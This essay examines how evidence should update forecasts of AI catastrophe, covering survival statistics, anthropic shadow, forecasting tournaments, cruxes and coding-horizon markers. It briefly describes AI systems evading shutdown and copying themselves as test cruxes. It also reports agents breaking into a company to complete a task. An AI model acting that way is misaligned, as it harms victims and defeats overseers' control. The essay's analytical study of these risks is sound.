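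A critic who wants to check an AI forecast after a year or two needs to know how much probability it gave to those years, not just its headline date.

### Two forecasts of a catastrophe

Predictions of catastrophe are much harder to check this way, because many of the people who make them think the catastrophe probably won't happen. Suppose that in 2022 one forecaster gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and another gave 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. Suppose also that the hazard rate implied by each forecast stays constant over the 78 years.

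Four years without a catastrophe multiply the odds on the worried forecast by about 0.99, and all 78 years from 2022 to 2100 multiply them by 0.80 (80% divided by 99.62%). Someone who was undecided between the two forecasts in 2022 would still be 45% confident in the worried one in 2100 if no catastrophe had occurred. If the hazard rates then continued unchanged, it would take more than 800 years without a catastrophe, counting from 2022, to cut the odds to a tenth of their 2022 value.

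Real forecasters disagree by this much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2023. The project asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical, most of them superforecasters, to work out why they disagreed. After eight weeks, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics. Using 0.12% instead of 0.38% in the calculation gives the same multipliers to two decimal places.

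The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. By the project's measure, one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The project had searched for informative questions, so the mere absence of a disaster by 2026 is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

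Much of that disagreement concerns timing. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being. If we treat each group's median as one person's forecast, a thousand years without any of these outcomes would multiply the odds favoring the concerned forecast over the skeptical one by 0.86.

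The groups were further apart about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. If AI hasn't replaced humans in this role by 2045, the odds on the concerned forecast will roughly halve, assuming the skeptics' hazard rate is constant. So this disagreement about AI's power is much easier to test than the one about catastrophe, though the test is still two decades away.

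### Fast progress and danger

The same reasoning applies to people who see each impressive new model as proof that the pessimists were right. Both groups in the institute's project expected powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group gave an 88% chance of it by 2100, and the skeptics gave 90%. Its arrival by then would therefore be very slight evidence for the skeptics, with a likelihood ratio of 88/90, or 0.98.

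The arrival of powerful AI could even widen the disagreement about catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, then once such AI exists, the concerned group's estimate would rise from 20% to 22.7% (20/88), while the skeptics' would barely change, from 0.12% to 0.13%.

A forecaster who had expected powerful AI around 2080 might raise their estimate of the danger if it arrived in 2030, because people would have had less time to prepare. But that wouldn't mean a rival's much higher estimate was right.

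AI progress can even make worried people less worried. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives a hypothetical example in which two people interpret the same news in opposite ways. A company releases a model that finds many previously unknown software flaws. Someone who expects developers to lose control of AI might conclude that its abilities are advancing faster than the developers' precautions. Someone else might see a warning that will prompt governments to act in time. Both know exactly what the model did, but the first person raises their estimate of the risk and the second lowers theirs.

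### Forecasts that an early check can refute

If an event has not happened by an early check, that is strong evidence against a forecaster who gave it a high chance of happening by then. The table compares several such forecasts with one that gave only a 2% chance, for an observer who began with no preference between them.

| Chance the forecast gave to the event before the check | Multiplier for its odds if the event hasn't happened | Observer's confidence in the forecast afterwards |
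|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.97 | 49% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1% |

Simon and Newell wrote in 1957 that a computer *would* be world chess champion within ten years. A forecast that confident belongs near the bottom of the table, and by the end of 1967 it had clearly failed. Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 was less confident. If "probably" meant 70%, its failure cuts the odds on his view to less than a third of what they were. David Sacks declared in August 2025 that the predicted take-off had been refuted, but it was not due until 2027 or later.

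A forecaster can also make a near claim and a distant one together, such as that AI will do most office work by 2027 and will probably escape human control by 2060. If AI still isn't doing most office work in 2028, the near claim has failed. How much that weakens the distant claim depends on whether both rested on the same reasoning.

### Repeated warnings

Warnings are a special case because people often repeat them. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Scott Alexander considers someone who knows that a danger lies ahead but not exactly where. A cautious person will start warning before the danger arrives, so the first few warnings will seem mistaken. Listeners will then stop paying attention and be unprepared when the danger comes.

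Alexander gives the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it's safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The patient then takes 250 mg and later 500 mg, ignoring a new warning each time, and is still fine. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

Alexander concludes that when a danger "will happen eventually", a warning that it might come now hasn't failed just because nothing happens this time. He is thinking partly of AI, where critics mock safety researchers for worrying about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵.

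The doctor's warnings were reasonable, but the example assumes that the harm "will happen eventually". Everyone agrees that a large enough dose of almost any drug will kill, whereas people disagree about whether any level of AI capability would be catastrophic. A fairer model has to allow that the danger may not exist.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a dangerous level exists, and that if it does, it's equally likely to be at any of the next ten steps. That gives 20 equally likely cases. In ten of them every step is safe, and in each of the other ten a different step is dangerous. Each safe step rules out one of the dangerous cases. After nine safe steps, 11 cases remain, and the tenth step is dangerous in one of them, a 1 in 11 chance.

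| Safe steps so far | Chance that a dangerous level exists | Chance that the next step is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 41% | 6% |
| 6 | 29% | 7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

Some people rightly say that nine safe steps should make everyone doubt the danger, because belief in it has fallen from 50% to 9%. But Alexander is also right that the next step deserves a warning, because it's nearly twice as dangerous as the first.

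This is a well-known result about searching for something that may not be there. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out the general formulas. If p is the starting chance that the thing exists and n is the number of places it could be, then after i failures

chance that it exists = p(n − i) / (n − ip)

chance that it's in the next place = p / (n − ip)

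Their main example is a letter that has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it's in the desk at all has fallen to 33%, while the chance that it's in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%.

They also discuss a party in a Graham Greene novel, where a rich man tells six guests that five crackers contain large cheques and one contains a bomb, which may be a hoax. One guest rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will never be as good again. If the bomb has a 50% chance of being real, then when the party starts, every place in the queue has the same 1-in-12 chance of being fatal. Someone at the back faces a more dangerous cracker if their turn comes, but it may never come. After five safe crackers, the guests should be much less convinced that there is a bomb, yet the last cracker has a 1-in-7 chance of killing whoever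 pulls it.

The same nine safe steps affect people differently if they start with different beliefs.

| Starting chance that a dangerous level exists | After nine safe steps | Danger of the first step | Danger of the tenth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 99% | 91% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 50% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The top row applies to Alexander's doctor and to Sherlock Holmes in a story that Falk and colleagues mention. Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each empty bust makes him more hopeful about the next, and no run of failures could make him doubt the theory. A worried forecaster as certain as Holmes will find every safe model more alarming than the last, while a skeptic who starts at 5% will reasonably see almost no change in the danger of the next step.

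The result also depends on the assumption that the danger must lie within the next ten steps. Suppose instead that the number of steps is unlimited and, if AI can be catastrophic, each new step has a 10% chance of being the dangerous one. Starting again from 50%, nine safe steps reduce the chance that AI can be catastrophic to 28%. The chance that the next step is dangerous *falls* from 5% to 2.8%, so each warning should be milder than the one before.

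Alexander's assumption is better for drugs, since a larger dose is closer to a lethal one. It also seems reasonable for anyone who expects the danger to begin around the point where AI can do everything its developers can, because each generation of models brings that point closer. Someone who has no idea where the danger would begin has less reason to think the next step is worse than the last.

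### False alarms and trust

Even if each warning was reasonable, a long run of false alarms should reduce trust in the person giving them. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful, warning only about steps with a 5% chance of disaster, or an alarmist who also warns about steps with a 0.1% chance. The chance that nine warnings pass without a disaster is 63% if the forecaster is careful and 99% if the forecaster is an alarmist. After nine such warnings, the listener should be only 39% confident that the forecaster is careful.

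This loss of credibility is small for nine false alarms in a row. If the forecaster had claimed a 50% chance of disaster each time, the chance of nine safe steps under those claims would have been only 1 in 512, and the listener's confidence in the forecaster would have fallen from 50% to about 0.2%.

Alexander's defense therefore works for a doctor who says "we don't know if it's safe", but not for one who says "this will kill you" at every dose. Many warnings about AI don't include a probability, so listeners can't tell which kind they are hearing. A speaker can sound certain and later claim to have meant only that disaster was possible. Listeners are entitled to judge such a speaker by how certain the warning sounded.

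Losing trust in a forecaster also doesn't make the next step safe. A patient whose doctor was wrong about 500 mg of a drug may stop believing the doctor, but the doctor's reliability doesn't change what 1,000 mg would do. Before taking that dose, the patient should look for other evidence about it, such as results from animals.

### Forecasts that seem impossible to refute

Later evidence can count against a forecast of a date even when early evidence can't, so a critic would be mistaken to dismiss such a forecast as unfalsifiable. In the example with medians five and 35 years away, 20 years without the event would multiply the odds on the shorter forecast by 0.09. Testing a forecast this way also requires someone to keep the original version, because moving the median later each year can be legitimate and still hide how long ago the first one passed.

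The objection is stronger against a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, because even 78 safe years would hardly count against it. But that forecast implies an 80% chance of no catastrophe, so safe years shouldn't easily refute it, just as one dry day doesn't discredit a forecaster who gave a 20% chance of rain. We can check weather forecasters because they make hundreds of such forecasts, but we can't check forecasts of human extinction that way.

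The skeptics' forecast has the same problem. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, the odds on the 0.38% forecast rise by a factor of only 1.25. Critics who call the higher forecast unfalsifiable should admit that survival would barely confirm the lower one.

A forecast's definitions can make it even harder to check. The institute's project counted a collapse of civilization as an existential catastrophe if the population stayed below one million for at least a million years. Nobody will be able to establish that by 2100, even if civilization has collapsed by then.

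*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* takes the likelihood argument much further. It claims that another safe year fits a theory of doom and a theory of safety equally well, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1, and even a thousand safe years would leave people's opinions unchanged. It therefore argues that a precise probability of an unprecedented catastrophe mostly reflects the forecaster's assumptions.

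That goes too far. If the worried forecaster assumes a constant hazard rate, set by a 20% risk over 78 years, a thousand safe years would multiply the odds on that view by about 0.06. The odds would stay the same only if the theory of doom and its rival made those years equally likely to be safe. If the theory concerns only superhuman AI, that condition holds until such AI exists. It no longer holds once such AI exists and the theory implies that disaster should follow.

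The article also treats the two theories as explaining all past events equally well. But people who disagree about doom usually disagree about other things too, such as how training shapes a model's goals or how companies behave under pressure. Anyone can investigate some of these disagreements today. The article suggests that rivals should agree in advance on events that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether each event should raise or lower their estimates.

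### The missing intelligence explosion

A theory that predicts catastrophe may also imply something visible earlier. If that earlier sign doesn't appear, this counts against the theory even before the catastrophe is due. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues this way against AI 2027 and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Both, he says, depend on reasoning that goes back to I. J. Good in the 1960s, in which AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate and becomes a superintelligence with lethal goals.

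El Louadi finds no example of sustained self-improvement by an AI in the 60 years since Good described it. He writes that humans devised every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025, and that attempts to make AI improve itself produced modest gains that soon leveled off. He concludes that the missing evidence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about a near-term catastrophe.

This kind of argument is legitimate, and it avoids the weakness of pointing out that everyone is still alive. How much the lack of an explosion should change our view depends on how likely the theory made one by November 2025, when he finished the paper. AI 2027 placed its explosion in 2027. If it had given a 5% chance of one by late 2025 and a skeptic had given none, the lack of one would multiply the odds on its view by 0.95. The same absence counts much more heavily against Good, who had expected explosive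 progress in 1978. But nobody in the intervening decades had a machine that could do the work of an AI researcher, so most of the 60 years are little evidence of what would happen once someone did.

El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of AI progress from 2012 to 2025 as evidence that no sudden acceleration took place. He calculated the curve from the growth in training computation, using a formula that links more computation to fewer errors, rather than from measurements of what AI could do. The formula is smooth, so the curve could bend sharply only if the growth in computation did. If an AI had found a much better training method, the curve would not have shown it.

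His other chart compares spending with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi sees this as a sign of diminishing returns. That may explain part of the slowdown, but gains also have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

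His claim that failures are becoming rarer would matter more, because it concerns danger instead of speed. He writes that catastrophic failure rates have fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year" with standard techniques, but he cites no measurements. If the claim were well established, it would count against the view that more capable AI is harder to control.

The paper also misstates the forecasts it criticizes. Its abstract says both publications claim that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, but AI 2027 is a scenario with two endings, and the book's prediction has no date. A critic who overstates how certain or immediate a forecast was will also overestimate how strongly the evidence counts against it.

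El Louadi acknowledges that data up to 2025 don't rule out a later acceleration. According to Anthropic, Claude has since taken on a much larger share of the company's AI research. Anyone who accepted El Louadi's argument in 2025 should also count this as evidence for acceleration.

Some early expectations of people worried about AI turned out wrong. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* says they used to debate whether a superhuman AI could escape from isolation and reach the internet. Its author knows of nobody who emphasized that companies might gradually connect increasingly general AI to the internet themselves, to make money. This is a reason to distrust detailed stories about how a catastrophe would unfold. But if the skeptics didn't foresee this either, it is little reason to prefer their view to that of the people who were worried.

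### Survival as evidence

If a prediction of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it. Anyone who looks back at old predictions of extinction will therefore find that all of them failed, even if some had a good chance of coming true.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented humans from evolving. Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars partly by counting past events. But if humans could only have evolved during a long quiet period, they will find one in their past however dangerous the universe is. The "shadow" in the title refers to the histories that nobody is around to observe.

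The effect on the record can be large. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 100 such histories, 50 have no catastrophe, and five have one that life survives. Observers looking back from those 55 histories will find a catastrophe in only five of them, or 9%, though the true chance was 50%. A commenter on *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* accepts the general form of this calculation but doesn't see why it should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

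The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks we shouldn't correct risk estimates for the anthropic shadow. He argues that what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether we could easily have had different evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues against this correction, though its author claims to be extremely uncertain.

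An example shows why Thomas's position is plausible. A skydiver picks at random between two identical-looking parachutes, one of a type that fails 1% of the time and one of a type that fails half the time. If she lands safely, she should be about 66% confident (99/149) that she picked the better one. Her survival is evidence about the parachute even though she would not have lived to consider the other result.

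One objection, that we should take our survival as given before weighing evidence, is harder to defend for AI than for asteroids. If we do take it as given, a safe record has the same probability on every theory, because it is the only record a survivor could have, so it can't favor any of them. This seems more natural for asteroids, since a quiet past may be the reason humans exist. But the people who made AI forecasts in 2022 already existed, and they could sensibly ask how likely they were to be alive in 2026.

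Whether survival counts as evidence makes almost no difference to an early check on AI. If it doesn't count, the odds on the 20% forecast don't change. If it does, four safe years multiply those odds by 0.99, and even 78 safe years would only reduce them to 0.80 times their original value.

If Thomas is right, humanity's survival is also evidence about the long list of failed doomsday predictions. If 20 past predictions of extinction had each carried an independent 10% chance of coming true, humanity would have had only a 12% chance of surviving them all. So most of them probably never had a serious chance of coming true. But this is weak evidence about AI, because a prophecy based on scripture and an argument about machine learning can fail for completely different reasons.

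Disasters short of extinction don't raise this problem, because survivors could check the forecast. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports results from the institute's 2022 tournament, in which the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that if a catastrophe happened, the chance of it leaving survivors would be about 70% by the experts' estimates and nearly 90% by the superforecasters'.

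## Which near-term evidence bears on long-term forecasts

People must choose between forecasts for 2100 before they can see the outcome, and the lack of a catastrophe so far barely favors either side. So they may trust whoever has forecast the recent past best, or look for a nearer event that rival forecasters disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried both approaches.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

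From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Nobody could check the answers for distant years in time to pay for accuracy, so on those questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

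According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans died within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
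| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. Even so, both groups would have spent the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks on risks from AI.

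Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The format may partly explain this. One participant, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

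### Scores on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results that happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
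| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, the exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results weren't independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. If we treat each group as one forecaster and count the results as a single surprise, they favor the experts by a factor of roughly 3. If we treated the results as independent, the factor would be about 65.

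In an experiment that Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind were furthest off. Metaculus users and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts therefore expected faster change than the superforecasters did in climate technology as well as in AI. Perhaps people who work on a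 technology tend to expect a lot of it, and AI happened to advance quickly.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

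Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The no-change rule can't help forecast a catastrophe, though, because it would predict every year that none will happen and would be right until one did.

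### Reading a correlation near zero

The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The accurate forecasters were about as worried as the inaccurate ones, as the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. Similarly, AI Digest survey respondents with shorter timelines were no more accurate about 2025 than those with longer ones.

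This is evidence against the claim that good forecasters clearly favor one side, but it doesn't rule out a modest relationship, because a score on 38 questions is partly luck. Suppose luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, and true skill has a correlation of 0.2 with low estimates of risk. The measured correlation would then be about 0.14, just below the roughly 0.15 needed for statistical significance in a sample of 169 people. Also, only some of the questions concerned AI, and someone who is good at predicting the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into AI.

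Asking more near-term questions would reduce the effect of luck, but it may not show whether the participants most or least concerned about AI risk forecast better. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between these two groups on 45 shorter-run indicators. People who make the same near-term forecasts get the same score, even if they disagree about 2100.

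The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress is still a reason for them to worry more. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The table compares those estimates with the same people's estimates without that assumption.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
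| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Someone who held both views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance (0.225/1). If the surprises of 2025 doubled that chance, the risk by 2100 would at most double, to 0.45%. Even certainty that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise the risk only to 1%, half of the 2% that the AI experts gave without assuming AGI. Most of the gap between the two groups would therefore remain even if the superforecasters fully accepted the experts' view of AI progress.

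Indirect evidence about who is more reliable is also mixed. Participants who were best at predicting the others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. But the superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another, perhaps because they are a small group who talk to each other a lot.

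A commenter noticed that some of the most successful entrants in a different forecasting contest (Metaculus, the forecasting group Samotsvety and possibly Peter Wildeford) gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter, whose own estimates are also higher, admitted that the sample was tiny and that confirmation bias may have helped them notice the pattern.

### Accuracy over decades

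Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. In the project that made them famous, most questions resolved within one to six months. There is very little evidence on whether their skill carries over to longer periods.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, gives several reasons besides vague wording why we can't answer that question from old forecasts. Most of these forecasts gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident. There was usually no simple rule to compare them with, and forecasters had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check their accuracy.

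The best direct evidence comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored these forecasts over five, ten and 25 years. They chose two subjects in which change is slow but not negligible, the spread of nuclear weapons and national borders.

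Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on border changes, where the specialists had shown no advantage over shorter periods. So a good short-range record is some evidence of long-range skill, at least on the same subject and when the causes change slowly. Knowing in 1997 which countries had reactors and hostile neighbors was probably still useful in 2015. It's much less clear that knowing how AI companies worked in 2022 will be useful in 2050.

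The results also depend on single events. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone slightly differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then. A ranking of forecasters based on a quiet period may therefore be a poor guide to who was right about the chance of disaster.

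The researchers list small samples, rushed forecasters, weak measures of expertise and a flawed probability scale among their study's faults. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, prefers this kind of systematic scoring to picking out one famous success or failure, but notes that the study covers only two slower-moving topics.

Distant forecasts can at least be coherent. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for a risk that stays constant:

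chance over T years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^T

A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war amounts to a 63% chance over a century. Many people underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate. Averaging the yearly figures, for example, would give only 1% for the whole century.

The tournament's participants seem to have avoided this mistake, though their forecasts could still be badly wrong. If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe implied by their forecasts for 2030 to 2050 stayed the same until 2100, the total risk by then would be about 16% for the AI experts and about 2.5% for the superforecasters. They gave 12% and 2.13%, which makes sense if the danger falls a little once people have learned to live with advanced AI.

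### Looking for cruxes

The institute's 2023 project brought worried and skeptical participants together to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

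Judging a possible crux requires estimates of the chance that it will happen and of the risk of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how much a good crux might matter. Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, their estimate falls to 0.4%. For a worried participant who puts the risk at 25%, a different crux has a 20% chance of lowering their estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%.

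One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics would worry more if this happened, because most of them distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see a demonstration. The worried participants would be relieved if it didn't, since AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. Still, the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

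The institute thinks a much better question may not exist. If people could foresee a question that would settle their dispute, they would probably already disagree less. Several weaker cruxes together might resolve more of the dispute than any one of them alone, but the project didn't measure how closely they were related.

The break-in by about 700 OpenAI agents in the summer of 2026 was the kind of real-world demonstration that the skeptics had asked for, but it probably doesn't meet the crux. It showed that the agents could hack into a company and work together, which is different from showing that they could copy themselves to other computers and keep running while people try to shut them down. The institute's summary gives those last two abilities only as examples, so a lenient judge might decide that the break-in counts. If no such finding comes, the crux will remain open until 2030.

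The skeptics also said that harmful power-seeking by AI would change their minds. The break-in counts only if committing a crime to complete an assigned task is a form of power-seeking. The worried participants cared more about progress in alignment research, so the incident might change the skeptics' views but not theirs.

Some of the most debated topics, including AI's effects on the economy in the next few years and progress in many of its capabilities, turned out to be weak cruxes, but both groups would have learned a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. Following peers is sensible if they have noticed new evidence, but if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, nobody will update their forecast.

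The two groups disagreed partly about where to start. The skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began with what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. This helps to explain why their forecasts for the next thousand years, which leave time for slow change, were much closer. One participant thought the policy response should be the same whether the estimate was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high.

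### What makes an indicator useful

A near-term event can help us choose between two long-term forecasts only if the forecasters disagree about it beforehand and someone can still measure it when the date arrives. The table below lists three invented indicators for 2030, and its last two columns show how the odds on the worried view would change.

| Indicator | Chance on the worried view | Chance on the skeptical view | Multiplier if it happens | Multiplier if it doesn't |
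|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a harder mathematics exam | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| An AI in a test copies itself and evades shutdown | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| An AI kills a million people | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 0.99 |

The exam can't help us judge which side is right, because both expect AI to pass. A million deaths would be very strong evidence, but both sides think them extremely unlikely by 2030, so this indicator will almost certainly not change the odds. The self-copying test is the most useful because either result would change the odds.

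Forecasters often choose questions such as whether AI will pass an exam, because they are easy to score. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters had together given a 96% probability. Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of the case for alarm about AI, but they agreed with the forecast because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Neither they nor people who are alarmed about AI will have to change their minds when it passes those exams.

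The tournament includes a better question, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom does, the odds favoring the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' should rise ninefold, and if he doesn't, they should fall by only about 8%.

### A coding marker for the end of 2026

As a near-term indicator, the AI Futures Project expects that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed 80% of the time at coding tasks that would take a person about 120 hours, or three work weeks.

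A three-week time horizon at the end of 2026 would fit Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from April. He requires an automated coder to handle one-year tasks, which are about four doublings beyond three weeks. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that length in spring 2028, close to his median of mid-2028. If the horizon were only one week at the end of 2026, AI would be about six months behind that schedule.

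But the marker may not distinguish his forecast from that of a rival who expects slower progress. If both started from the same horizon in April and the rival expected it to double every seven months, their forecasts for the end of December would differ by a factor of about two. A small measurement error could hide that difference.

Measurement is an even bigger obstacle. METR considers its estimates of the 50% horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, unreliable above 16 hours. A system with an 80% horizon of 120 hours would have an even longer 50% horizon, far beyond that range. To measure it, METR would need new tasks and would have to know how long they take people. Timing three programmers on each of 20 three-week tasks would require 180 weeks of work.

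If nobody can measure the horizon in December, supporters and critics will be able to disagree about whether AI reached it. The forecasters could avoid this by naming a substitute test now. Companies might give an AI system 20 real projects that their engineers expect to take three weeks, and outside reviewers could decide which results to accept. A system that succeeds 80% of the time would have a 91% chance of completing at least 14, compared with 6% for one that succeeds half the time. The engineers' estimates would be rough, but the test would still be much better than having no result.

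Even a clear result would mainly be evidence about how fast AI is improving. It would do little to settle the argument about catastrophe, because both sides in the 2023 project already expected powerful AI.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on any estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They argue that a government restricting people's freedom must be able to justify the number behind its decision, and that nobody can do this for AI. They don't object to stating a probability for a unique event.

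They consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction by AI. The first is to count similar past events, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no set of similar events. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. The third is personal judgement, but the tournament's estimates varied enormously. A quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by 2100 at least a 12% chance, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the chart.

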